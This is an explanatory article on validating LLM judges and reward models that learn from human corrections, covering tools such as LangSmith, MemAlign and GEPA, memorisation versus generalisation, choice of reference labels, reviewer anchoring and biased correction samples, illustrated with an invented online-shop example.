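# Validating evaluators that learn from human corrections

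## How evaluators learn from human corrections

Products built on language models produce far more text than people can check, so many companies use a second model to check it. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score, label or compare outputs against stated criteria, such as whether an answer is correct, whether a reply is polite, or which of two summaries is better. A reward model has no written criteria. Developers train it on human preferences to give any output a single numerical score, and they mostly use these scores to train other models.

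Both kinds of evaluator sometimes disagree with the people they stand in for. *MemAlign*, an announcement by the data company Databricks of a tool for correcting LLM judges, gives an example from customer support. A customer complained about two charges in one month, and the bot explained that a change of payment method had caused the second charge, which would be reversed within five to seven business days. The judge passed this reply because it answered the question, explained the cause and gave a timeline. The human expert failed it as accurate but cold, because the company wants such replies to open with reassurance, which a general-purpose model has no way of knowing.

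A learned evaluator is a model that scores or labels outputs and is updated using human corrections. A correction is a human verdict, often with a reason, that replaces the evaluator's verdict on an item. Results tend to look good quickly because the evaluator stops repeating the mistakes people have pointed out. These results do not show whether it would judge replies nobody has read yet as those people would.

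### One correction, step by step

In an invented example, an online shop's assistant answers customers, and an LLM judge marks each reply acceptable or not acceptable. Every week three reviewers, A, B and C, read a batch of the judge's verdicts and correct the ones they think are wrong.

A customer writes that a lamp arrived with a cracked base. The assistant sends a link to the returns form and promises a refund within ten days. The judge marks the reply acceptable, reasoning that it solves the customer's problem. Reviewer A changes the verdict to not acceptable and explains that the shop collects damaged goods itself, so the customer should not have to post anything. The record now holds the item (the customer's message and the reply), the judge's verdict, A's verdict and A's reason. An update uses this record to change something that affects later verdicts. The following week, a customer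 reports a cracked vase and the assistant sends the same link. The judge either fails the reply or passes it again.

The vase is the case that matters to the shop. Running the judge on the lamp reply again would only show that it had received and retained the correction. A useful third case is a customer who simply dislikes an undamaged lamp. The returns form is the right answer there, so a judge that now fails every reply containing the form has overgeneralized from A.

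Commercial tools run the same cycle. *Aligning LLM-as-a-Judge with Human Preferences* (Chase, 2024) describes it in LangSmith, a platform for monitoring and testing language-model applications. The judge gives a verdict, users correct it in the same interface, and LangSmith stores the correction and uses it in the judge's next run. MLflow, an open-source toolkit for similar work, runs the cycle in batches. According to MLflow's *Judge Alignment*, each trace (the logged record of one run of the application) must have a judge verdict and a human verdict under the same name. A function called align() then compares the two and produces a new judge. Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* describes the same sequence, with domain experts reviewing and correcting the judge's first verdicts.

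LangSmith stores an example only when someone changes a score, so its store consists of the judge's mistakes. MLflow's align() also takes verdicts that the reviewer confirmed, and MLflow recommends at least 30% positive and 30% negative examples. If the shop's judge errs mainly by being lenient, nearly every example in a store of mistakes will be labelled "not acceptable", which may make the judge too strict on replies that were fine.

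Tools differ a good deal in how they update an evaluator from human corrections, and these differences affect how much the evaluator can memorise. Memorising here means reproducing a human verdict on an item only because the evaluator has stored something specific to that item.

### Corrections stored as examples in the prompt

LangSmith adds human corrections to the judge's prompt as few-shot examples, placed before the item to be judged. According to LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples*, each example has the same fields as the judge's prompt, such as the question and the response, plus the corrected score and the reviewer's explanation. The prompt includes five examples by default, and if more are stored, LangSmith picks among them at random.

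The prompt includes up to five corrections picked at random, so once the store holds more than five, each correction has a 5/*n* chance of being included, where *n* is the number in the store. Reviewer A's lamp correction is certain to be included while the store holds five or fewer, but has a one in forty chance when it holds 200. This kind of judge can memorise an item perfectly, because the item and its answer may appear in the prompt word for word, but under the default settings they usually won't once the store has grown. Reviewers may then find that a mistake they fixed in March is back in May. The shop could raise the number of examples, but longer prompts bring problems of their own.

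Chase expected the judge to become steadily better aligned as corrections accumulate, but offered no measurements. The gains measured elsewhere are modest. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes putting labelled examples from 20 of 30 human-scored items into the judge's prompt and testing on the other ten, where a measure of agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The judge's tendency to score completeness too low also shrank, from −0.12 to −0.08, as half-point disagreements fell from seven to five. Seven half-points divided by 30 items, not ten, gives 0.12, so this second improvement seems to include the items used in the prompt.

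Van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, found that putting examples in the prompt barely improved older models' average agreement with human evaluators. They gave three models one example for each possible label, chosen from items on which the human evaluators agreed. Average agreement rose by 0.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.14% for Mixtral 8x7B, and fell by 1.4% for Llama 3 70B. Results varied widely by task, and Claude's agreement on the fluency of summaries rose from 4.5% to about 36%. Newer models follow examples better, so these results aren't conclusive, but they are a reason not to assume that a judge has learned something just because the examples are in its prompt.

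### Corrections distilled into rules and retrieved cases

MemAlign, the Databricks tool, keeps two stores. When reviewers give feedback, a language model extracts general guidelines from their reasons and adds them to the first store, which Databricks calls semantic memory. From A's correction, it might extract the guideline "Replies about damaged goods must offer collection." The second store, episodic memory, holds the individual cases, particularly the ones the judge got wrong.

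For each new item, the judge's prompt includes all the guidelines but only the most relevant cases. MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)* retrieves five cases by default, using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. For the cracked vase, it would probably retrieve the cracked lamp.

When a corrected item is judged again, MemAlign's search should retrieve that same item, since nothing is more similar to it. If the lamp reply came up again, for example, the judge's prompt should include the earlier copy with A's verdict attached, and the judge could simply copy it. MLflow's documentation does not discuss this, but it follows from the design, and it means MemAlign memorises corrections far more reliably than drawing five examples at random would. Memorisation can also happen more loosely through the guidelines, since a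 rule extracted from one reviewer's remark may fit that reviewer's cases and few others.

Similarity search also spreads mistakes. Databricks' *Memory scaling for AI agents* reports that agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) cited earlier notebooks that were wrong, then reused the results with more confidence. The same risk applies to judges. If A had misremembered the shop's policy on damaged goods, the judge would retrieve the error as a precedent for every later reply about breakage. MemAlign makes such errors repairable, because a team can read the guidelines in the judge's instructions and use MLflow's `unalign()` function to remove what the judge learned from particular traces.

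### Corrections as labels in a prompt search

Other tools treat the human verdicts as an answer key and search for a prompt that scores well against it. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one such search. GEPA begins by splitting the labelled items into a feedback set and a selection set, and then works in rounds:

1. It takes a prompt from its pool of candidates and runs it on a small batch from the feedback set.
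2. It shows a language model the prompt, the outputs, the scores and any written comments, and that model proposes a revised prompt.
3. If the revision scores better on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the whole selection set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set. Until then, it chooses which prompt to build on by drawing at random from those that do best on at least one selection item, favouring those that lead on many. In tests, the search soon got stuck when it always built on the current leader.

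For a judge, the score is whether its verdict matches the reviewer's, and the reviewer's reason serves as the written comment. MLflow's *GEPA Alignment Optimizer* needs at least ten labelled traces and by default allows four evaluation calls per training example, so fifty corrected replies would allow 200 calls. Agrawal and colleagues used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per task in their searches on a small open model, so a judge on default settings gets a much shorter search than the published ones. The published results also don't cover judges. Across six tasks, including mathematics, question answering and instruction following, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average on held-out items from about 53 to 65.

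SIMBA is an alternative from the same programming library, DSPy. Databricks' *Align judges with humans* says it refines the judge's instructions step by step from human feedback, and MLflow's *SIMBA Alignment Optimizer* sets the same minimum of ten labelled traces. SIMBA used to be MLflow's default method, but the default is now MemAlign.

A rewritten prompt has no retrieval step that returns stored answers, so memorising takes subtler forms, such as details from training examples leaking into the instructions. One of the GEPA prompts that Agrawal and colleagues print, for a system that searches documents in two steps, recommends queries such as "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", which looks very much like a leftover from a training question. The shop's optimised prompt might likewise end up with a sentence about lamps.

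Selection can also inflate the measured agreement, even when the prompt contains nothing specific to the labelled replies. Suppose GEPA has ten candidate prompts for the shop's judge, each of which agrees with the reviewers on 70% of new replies, and their errors are independent. On a selection set of 25 replies, their scores will differ by chance, and the best of the ten will on average score a little over 80%. Real candidates descend from one another and share many errors, so the bias is usually smaller, but it is always upward. Measuring how good the selected prompt is therefore requires labels that were not used to select it.

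For tasks where the user wants the best answers to one fixed list of problems, Agrawal and colleagues recommend putting the full list into both sets so that GEPA can "overfit" it. A team that supplies all its corrections for both purposes also lets GEPA overfit them, but unintentionally.

### Corrections fitted into numbers

The remaining methods leave the prompt's wording unchanged and fit numbers to the human labels. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) does this with soft prompts. A language model converts each word or part of a word into a vector before processing it. A soft prompt is a short run of extra vectors, placed before the input, that don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts only these vectors, so that the model gives a higher probability to the score people gave. Janusko and colleagues used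 32 vectors, which is 131,072 adjustable numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, where each vector has 4,096 entries.

Janusko and colleagues used e-commerce chatbot replies, 9,615 for training and 1,941 for testing, each scored by three people for bias, toxicity and personalisation. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Soft prompts beat the same model with a short written rubric in all 12 combinations of model and dimension, sometimes by a wide margin; on bias, the smallest Qwen model rose from −0.76 to 0.75. However, they tried two starting points for the vectors and reported whichever did better on the test set, which is the kind of selection just described. A longer written guideline, with no training, also raised the larger Qwen model from −0.40 to 0.76 on toxicity, so some of these judges mainly needed clearer instructions.

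A soft prompt can absorb what is peculiar to its training data, such as which scores these annotators favoured and how this chatbot phrases things. Janusko and colleagues tested for this by running the toxicity judges on 940 texts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements that don't involve shops or customers. Agreement improved there too, which suggests the prompts had not simply memorised their training data, but it reached only 0.62 for the best judge and 0.41 for the next. Nearly ten thousand labels give the prompt's vectors plenty to generalise from, but a shop with fifty corrections would have to fit the same 131,072 numbers to far fewer examples.

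At the opposite extreme, van den Burg and colleagues do not touch the judge and only translate its verdicts. Write each judge label as a row with a 1 in the position of the chosen label and 0 elsewhere, stack the rows into a matrix **Z**, and do the same with the human labels to get **Y**. Their map is the solution of a regularised least-squares problem:

**W** = (**Z**ᵀ**Z** + λ**I**)⁻¹ **Z**ᵀ**Y**

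With λ close to zero, as in their experiments, this reduces to counting. The entry for judge label *z* and human label *y* is the share of items the judge labeled *z* that people labeled *y*. A new verdict *z* then becomes the human label most often paired with it.

Such a map cannot memorise items, because it receives only the judge's label. It can also learn very little when the judge has only two labels. Suppose the shop's judge marked 800 replies acceptable, and reviewers agreed on 560 of them. It marked another 200 not acceptable, and reviewers agreed on 140. Most verdicts in both groups are right, so the map leaves every verdict unchanged, including the 300 known errors.

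With more labels, the map can correct a consistent mismatch between the model's labels and the human's. In one task, a nurse classified answers to medical questions and often chose "not medical" where the models chose "non-serious". Relabelling raised Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with the nurse on held-out items from 6% to 80%. Van den Burg and colleagues report an average improvement of 142% across 29 tasks and three models, but a couple of tasks where agreement started very low account for most of that figure. For Claude, the average is 117%, but it would be about 14% without the nurse's task and the task of rating the fluency of summaries. On the fluency task, agreement for all three models rises from below 5% to within a percentage point of 80%, as would happen if the map gave nearly every summary the most common human label. The judge would then be no better at telling good summaries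 from bad ones, despite the high agreement.

Reward-model training adjusts the most numbers, often every weight in the network. It usually uses pairs of outputs in which a person preferred one, and it lowers the loss −log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where *r*₁ is the model's score for the preferred output, *r*₂ is its score for the other, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A's bare verdict on the lamp reply would not fit this format, so A would have to supply a better reply or the developers would have to train on single labels. A network with billions of weights can fit a few hundred corrections exactly, even if they have nothing in common, and it contains no list of stored cases that a reviewer could read and prune.

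### MemAlign on seen and unseen items

Few developers publish results on corrected and new items side by side, but Databricks did so in a test of its own product, MemAlign. It compared MemAlign with three prompt optimisers: GEPA on its light budget, SIMBA and MIPROv2. The data covered five kinds of judgment, including safety, answer correctness and preference between two responses. Databricks used 50 examples from each dataset for training and the rest for testing. It gave each judge the training examples in portions and scored the judge on both sets after each portion. It ran each experiment three times, with GPT-4.1 mini as the underlying model.

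On seen examples, MemAlign scored highest throughout, often above 90%, while the others tended to level off in the 70s and 80s. Most of that lead disappeared on unseen examples, where MemAlign beat the optimisers on answer correctness and roughly tied with them on everything else.

Databricks presents the first result as protection against regression, since a mistake that reviewers have fixed stays fixed. That is a real benefit, but it is also what one would expect from a judge that can look up the answer. Databricks reads the second result as a sign that MemAlign extracts transferable knowledge and is not only memorising. A tie with other methods is not enough to show that, since all of them may have learned little. The improvement over the uncorrected judge on new items is better evidence. Databricks reports that this improvement is visible after two to ten examples, particularly on answer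 correctness and on narrow criteria such as the use of humour. In its comparison on one dataset, corrections with written reasons had a slight edge over bare labels up to about five examples, and the gap then narrowed.

A second trial, also from inside Databricks, tested only on items the judge had not learned from. Nosov, Martinović and colleagues, in *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, had experts score 50 machine-generated data-science notebooks from 1 to 3 on nine dimensions, with a short justification each time. They aligned the judge on three quarters of the notebooks, scored the remaining quarter, and rotated until every notebook had served as a test. The average gap between judge and expert narrowed significantly on three of the nine dimensions:

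| Dimension | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | 0.680 | 0.180 |
| Model use | 0.562 | 0.125 |
| Data imputation | 0.474 | 0.053 |

These gains on unseen work are large, but the confidence intervals used to call them significant are too narrow. Nosov and colleagues computed them from resamples of 100 notebooks when they had only 50, which shrinks the intervals by a factor of about 1.4. On data exploration, where the experts disagreed most among themselves, the aligned judge did slightly worse than the original.

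They also removed the stored cases, leaving the judge only the guidelines. They expected this to help because 50 notebooks seemed too few for the search to find a good match, but the results got worse on almost every dimension. The gain on data imputation disappeared, and the error on experiment logging rose from 0.06 to 0.40. So the cases that let a judge copy old answers also accounted for much of its accuracy on new notebooks. Deleting them to remove the memorising would also remove some of the learning, so a team has to use measurement to tell the two apart.

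### Why agreement on the whole pool misleads

The shop's reviewers have now given verdicts on 1,000 replies, and the original judge agrees with them on 700. The shop has given the judge corrections for 200 of its 300 errors. In the worst case, the judge memorises those corrections and learns nothing else. When rerun on the same 1,000 replies, it would agree with the reviewers on 900, raising the shop's dashboard figure from 70% to 90%. It would still agree with them on only 70% of next week's replies.

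If *a* is the judge's original agreement and *c* is the share of its errors that it has memorised, its agreement on the pool is *a* + *c*(1 − *a*), which here is 0.70 + ⅔ × 0.30 = 0.90. This figure doesn't depend on how the judge performs on new items. As reviewers work through the backlog, *c* approaches 1 and agreement approaches 100%, so a weekly chart of agreement mostly tracks how many corrections A, B and C have made.

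Leaving out the corrected replies does not solve the problem. The remaining 800 replies contain 700 agreements, or 87.5%. Reviewers corrected errors, so excluding those replies removes errors and leaves a pool that is easier than the shop's real traffic.

Agreement on the pool is also a poor guide when the judge has learned something. Suppose the corrections also fix one in five of the judge's errors on replies it hasn't seen. Agreement on new replies rises from 70% to 76%, which is a worthwhile gain. On the pool, 20 of the 100 uncorrected errors disappear too, so agreement is 92%, compared with 90% if the judge had learned nothing. The dashboard therefore shows a difference of only two points between a judge that has learned nothing and one that has learned a fair amount, while the difference on new replies is six points.

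MLflow supplies a short function that runs the old and new judges over a list of traces and reports the accuracy of each and the difference. It would report an improvement of 0.20 on the shop's pool, but zero on fresh replies with fresh human verdicts. Because the result depends on which labelled replies the shop puts in the list, teams keep several separate sets of them.

The same question applies to published claims of improvement, and sometimes it is also unclear what the percentage measures. MLflow promises 30–50% fewer false positives and negatives from aligned judges but cites no data. Databricks has promised 30–50% better agreement with people. For a judge that starts at 70% agreement, MLflow's claim would mean reaching 79–85%, while Databricks's claim, taken as a relative gain, would mean reaching 91–105%.

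## Choosing the human judgment to validate against

A judge's agreement rate also depends on which human verdicts it has to match, and can be high for one choice and low for another. A reference label is the human verdict that a team scores its evaluator against. At the online shop, the reference label for a reply could be reviewer A's verdict, the verdict given by at least two of the three reviewers, or the verdict they settled on after discussion. The shop could also keep all three votes and test whether the judge predicts how the reviewers split.

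### One expert, a majority or a panel

A single expert suits questions that one person has the knowledge or authority to settle. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that respond to computer break-ins, used one security expert to check its LLM judges. The expert graded ten agent runs at each of 60 randomly chosen checkpoints, using the judges' rubric but without seeing their scores. The expert's scores were within one point of the judges' on 98% of the checkpoints. In the shop, the manager who wrote the returns policy could decide alone whether a reply states it correctly.

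Labels from only one person don't show where another competent person would disagree. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently evaluated the same 60 test cases from an LLM application, and the judge agreed with one of them on 80% and the other on 73%. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.44 with the first person and 0.15 with the second. Depending on which person it had hired, a team could have concluded that the judge was fairly good or nearly useless.

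A majority vote removes many individual mistakes and suits criteria on which the reviewers have equal standing. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research-integrity norms, three people independently labelled 1,000 responses, and two LLM judges each agreed with the majority on about 91% of them. A majority label omits the margin of the vote, so disagreeing with a 2–1 verdict lowers a judge's score as much as disagreeing with a 3–0 one.

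Combining several people's ratings also makes high agreement easier to reach. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared a judge with the mean of three raters and found correlations ranging from 0.58 for image generation to 0.16 for inventing acronyms. It treats agreement among the raters as a practical ceiling for the judge. But in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), which also averaged three ratings per answer, the judge agreed with the average better than the raters agreed with one another, probably because averaging cancels some of each rater's noise.

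The same thing happens with votes. Suppose A, B and C each apply the shop's policy correctly to 80% of replies, the judge applies it correctly to 90%, and all their errors are independent. Two reviewers agree with each other on 68% of replies, while the judge agrees with any one reviewer on 74% and with the majority on 82%. The shop should compare the 74% with the 68% if it wants to claim that the judge agrees with people more often than they agree with each other.

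Adding more annotators won't fix errors caused by information they all lack. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers mark whether messages written by AI assistants leaked private information or omitted something relevant to the task. They compared the crowd's majority labels with their own carefully checked labels on 60 messages. Kappa was 0.62 for leaks and 0.39 for omissions. The crowdworkers saw two candidate messages for each task but not the emails and notes behind them, so they mostly noticed an omission when the other message included the missing fact.

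In such cases an adjudicated label is better. People label the item separately, and then a panel or a senior reviewer resolves their disagreements using the full record. This takes more time, and the final label doesn't show how much people disagreed, so the team has to keep the original votes to preserve that information.

### Replies with more than one defensible verdict

Some disagreements survive any amount of discussion. One reviewer finds a reply brisk and another finds it rude, and neither has overlooked anything. The target can then be the full distribution of ratings, which Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, define as the share of annotators who chose each label:

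P(*k* | *x*) = (number of people who gave item *x* the label *k*) / (number of people who labelled *x*)

This is the right target if the shop wants to know how many customers would find a reply rude, or if an objection from a minority matters. But it needs many ratings per item. Suppose 70% of all possible reviewers would accept a reply. Three reviewers drawn at random will be unanimous 37% of the time, which hides the disagreement, and 22% of the time their majority will reject the reply. Lyu and colleagues cite other researchers who collected 100 annotations per item for sentence pairs from two existing datasets. The new majority differed from the original one on 25% of items from the first dataset and 32% from the second, although these items were selected subsets and not typical of the datasets.

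Even a full distribution can mislead, because a split vote may come from reviewers who disagree or from reviewers who thought either verdict would do and had to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate the two by asking for a response set, meaning every verdict the reviewer considers reasonable. Their model of an ordinary forced choice is

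**O** = **F** **E** **θ**

Here **θ** lists the share of reviewers who would give each response set after careful thought. The matrix **E** accounts for lapses of attention, **F** describes how people pick one verdict from their set, and **O** is the distribution of votes the team observes.

Suppose that for one of the shop's replies, 30% of reviewers think only "acceptable" is reasonable, 20% think only "not acceptable" is, and 50% would defend either, with no lapses. If the undecided half choose "acceptable" 80% of the time, the vote is 70% for "acceptable" (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8). A judge with the same views that chooses "acceptable" only 20% of the time when undecided will choose it in 40% of runs (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2). A forced-choice comparison counts this difference as a misreading of the reply, although the judge differs from the reviewers only in how it chooses when undecided.

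Such differences can lead a team to pick the wrong judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of the same paper, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though a gap that large was not typical. The shop can easily remedy this by adding a third button for "either verdict is defensible".

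### Criteria that form during grading

All these targets assume that reviewers know what they are looking for before they start. A study of EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks on a language model's outputs, suggests that they often don't. Nine industry practitioners who had built LLM applications each used it for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. In the sample task, a model had to extract and describe up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, excluding hashtags. Participants wrote criteria or edited suggested ones, and graded outputs with a thumbs up or down. EvalGen chose the checks that best matched their grades.

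Grading changed people's criteria. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. So people worked out the criteria they needed for grading through the grading itself. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* credits Shankar and colleagues (2024) with documenting this effect and naming it criteria drift.

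The study was small, and it did not count how many grades would have changed. Participants might have settled on stable criteria with another hour or two, though the researchers doubted it because the criteria kept adapting to the model's outputs, and a new model produces different outputs. One participant twice failed an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Labels like these look reliable but reflect a standard the reviewer no longer holds.

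Revising the criteria can change many labels. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duolingo, the language-learning company, relabelled sentences according to what they reveal about the speaker, such as age, gender or diet. After studying real sentences, the company's language experts replaced the brief original guidelines with fuller ones, under which "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer marks the speaker as vegetarian. One annotator per language then relabelled between 2,362 and 3,000 sentences for each attribute. For the labels "male" and "female", kappa between old and new labels was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. These figures overstate the change across the whole collection, because Gao and colleagues deliberately oversampled sentences whose old label a model had disputed.

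Early labels that nobody revisits favour judges that follow the old standard. Suppose the shop's reviewers label 200 replies, and after the first 80 they decide that any reply about damaged goods must offer collection. Ten of the first 80 replies break this rule but are labelled "acceptable", while 15 of the next 120 break it and are labelled "not acceptable". Compare two judges that are perfect except that one applies the new rule and the other ignores it. The first agrees with 190 of the 200 labels (95%), and the second with 185 (92.5%). If the reviewers updated the early labels, the scores would be 100% and 87.5%. If they had instead adopted the rule after the 120th reply and left the earlier labels alone, the judge that ignores it would have scored higher than the one that applies it.

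The shop therefore has to relabel old replies whenever a new or changed criterion could alter their verdict, which in this example means every early reply about damaged goods. Rewording a criterion only to clarify existing practice shouldn't require relabeling, and the shop can check this by having someone relabel a small random sample of old replies without seeing the earlier labels. To reduce the work, one EvalGen participant suggested making everybody look at 20 examples before choosing any criteria.

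Relabeling only the items on which the judge and the old label disagree inflates agreement because, with two possible verdicts, every changed label will then match the judge. If the judge agrees with 160 of 200 labels and the shop revises 12 of the other 40, agreement rises from 80% to 86%. But if eight of the 160 matching labels are also outdated, revising them too would bring agreement down to 82%. Gao and colleagues kept about one agreement for every two disagreements in their sample, which at least makes it possible to find outdated labels in both groups.

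### Reviewers who have already seen the judge's verdict

In the shop's weekly routine, reviewers read the judge's verdict before deciding whether to correct it. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring, so these reviewers' judgments are not an independent reference for validating the judge.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who assigned themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, to quotes from community discussions. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, and others saw GPT-4's suggested themes as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted.

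Groups that saw GPT-4's suggested themes chose between 81% and 87% of them, while unaided groups chose 40%. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of assigned themes that are right with the share of right themes that the model found. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced. Llama 3.1's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. The suggestions made people more confident but did not save time.

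Some of the increase may be improvement, since a suggestion can point out a theme that a reader missed. The task was also subjective and the workers weren't experts, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether specialists would be less influenced. But even when a suggestion helps, the resulting label can't show whether the model and people would have agreed independently. Using several reviewers doesn't reveal the problem, because they all see the same suggestion. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five reviewers chose was 8% when they worked unaided and 38% when the themes were already highlighted, so agreement among reviewers can be a result of the suggestions.

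If reviewers working alone would disagree with the judge on a share *d* of replies, and they give way on a share *s* of those, the measured agreement is 1 − *d*(1 − *s*). The shop measured 70%. If its reviewers give way on a quarter of these disagreements, *d* is 40%, so reviewers working alone would agree with the judge on only 60% of replies.

The remedy is to have people record their verdict before they see the AI's. In two experiments on legal judgments, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found that when the AI's assessment was wrong, people who judged before seeing it were more accurate than those who judged afterwards. Seeing a correct assessment before judging appeared to help in the first experiment, but the benefit was not significant in the larger second one. Blind labelling therefore seems to prevent errors with little loss when the AI is right.

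Published audits don't always hide the judges' verdicts from the people checking them. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), people checked 272 results with the judges' verdicts in view and agreed with 96% of them. That could reflect good judges, anchoring or both. High agreement alone can't show which, since the expert in *SecRespond* graded blind and also agreed closely with the judges.

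University of New Hampshire objects that blind labelling leaves people without support on a hard task. Scoring a long answer against a complex rubric is tiring, and two people will often read the rubric differently. The paper recommends having experts list the pieces of information a good answer must contain and a language model look for them in the outputs. This suits replies that must state certain facts, but it helps less with tone, and someone still has to check the model's matches.

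Annotators can also get help after their first verdict. Tamber and colleagues had each annotator submit labels and reasons, and only then showed an AI-written comparison that listed what each of the two messages contained without judging either. Annotators could then revise their answers. They present this as a way to catch oversights without anchoring the initial labels, but it doesn't protect the revised labels from anchoring. The shop should store both sets, using the initial labels to measure agreement and giving the revisions and reasons to a third person, who can adjudicate where the initial labels conflict.

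### Judgments made before and after acting

A blind verdict can still come too early. When reviewer A reads a promise of a refund within ten days, nobody knows whether the refund will arrive. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, studied how such judgments change. Eight people used a browser extension called BITE for two weeks. It prompted them to rate a chatbot conversation when it ended, and again when an email on a related subject suggested that they had acted on the conversation. Of 182 conversations, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

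| Rating | Changed (of 71) | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Of the 161 changes in opinion, 132 were for the worse. One participant, relying on ChatGPT's description, had told colleagues about a workplace policy, and a colleague then pointed out that the policy had been repealed.

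The evidence is thin, though. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it would not remain so after a standard correction for testing five ratings. An email on the same subject isn't proof that anyone acted, and more than two thirds of the captured conversations were about homework. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also acknowledge that hindsight may bias the second rating. The study is a good reason to collect delayed judgments, but a team can't use it to predict how much its own judgments would change.

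Which judgment to use depends on what the evaluator is for. If the shop's judge screens replies before they go out, its reference should be the verdict a careful reviewer could reach from the conversation and the shop's policies at that moment. If the shop wants to know whether its assistant solves problems, it should label replies a few weeks later, when the outcome is known, and accept that no judge reading only the text will match those labels perfectly. The shop should keep the two judgments in separate fields. If a courier loses a parcel and a reviewer changes the old verdict to "not acceptable", that correction would teach the judge to fail a reply that had nothing wrong with it.

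### Working through a disagreement

When the judge and the reference label differ, the judge may be wrong, but so may the label or the written criterion. The shop can find out in this order:

1. A reviewer who hasn't seen the case labels it blind, with the written criterion at hand. If this exposes a slip in the original label, such as an overlooked sentence, the label is wrong.
2. If the label holds, the reviewers check whether the criterion, read literally, leads to it. If it does, the judge is wrong.
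3. If the criterion leads to the judge's verdict, or doesn't settle the case, the criterion is wrong. The reviewers rewrite it and relabel every old item the change could affect.
4. If the reviewers conclude that both verdicts are defensible, they record that and don't count the case as an error.

Suppose the criterion says that replies about damaged goods must offer collection. Three disagreements might then turn out as follows:

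| Reply | Label | Judge | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a returns form for a cracked vase | Not acceptable | Acceptable | The judge, which missed the rule |
| Refunds a scratched £4 phone case and lets the customer keep it | Acceptable | Not acceptable | The criterion, which should allow a refund without a return |
| Offers to collect a broken plate, in the last line | Not acceptable | Acceptable | The label, because the reviewer missed the last line |

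If the shop treated all three as corrections, the judge would learn one useful rule, one unexplained exception and one mistake.

Step 1 needs a rule for doubtful cases. At Duolingo, a senior expert made the final decision and kept the original label unless there was clear evidence against it. This stops labels from shifting towards the most recent argument, including the judge's. The rule works for suspected labelling mistakes but not after a change of criterion, because the original label was based on the old one.

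Each label, criterion and judge needs a version number, and the shop should keep the old versions and the reason for each change. Suppose judge 5 agreed with 82% of the labels made under criterion 3, and a month later judge 6 agrees with 88% of the labels for the same replies under criterion 4. The shop can also run judge 5 against the new labels. If it agrees with 87% of them, five of the six points come from the relabelling and one from the new judge.

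## Keeping test labels separate from corrections

The several hundred labelled replies in the shop's store of corrections would make an unreliable test of the judge, even if their labels are reliable. Using them would require no new labelling, but a judge that has learned from them may have memorized them. Even a judge that had never seen them would get a misleading score, because of the way replies get into the store.

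### Which mistakes become corrections

Reviewers can correct a mistake only if they see the reply and notice that the verdict is wrong. Suppose the shop's judge makes 100 mistakes in a month, passing 60 bad replies and failing 40 good ones. Someone has to rewrite every failed reply, so reviewers notice 36 of the 40 wrongful failures. Passed replies go straight to the customer, and reviewers skimming the log notice only 24 of the 60 wrongful passes. Of the 60 corrections collected, 60% are for verdicts that were too strict. But 60% of the judge's mistakes were too lenient, so an update based on these corrections could make it even more lenient.

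Testing on these corrections alone would give even stranger results. The original judge would score 0%, because it got every one of them wrong, while a judge that tossed a coin would score about 50%.

The simplest remedy is an audit sample. The shop draws replies at random from everything its assistant sent, and reviewers label all of them without seeing the judge's verdicts. Skipping the dull or difficult ones would bring the bias back.

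Sometimes the shop will want to look harder at some replies than others. It can still estimate overall agreement if it knows the chance each reply had of being in the sample:

estimated agreement = Σ(*a*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ) / Σ(1/*π*ᵢ)

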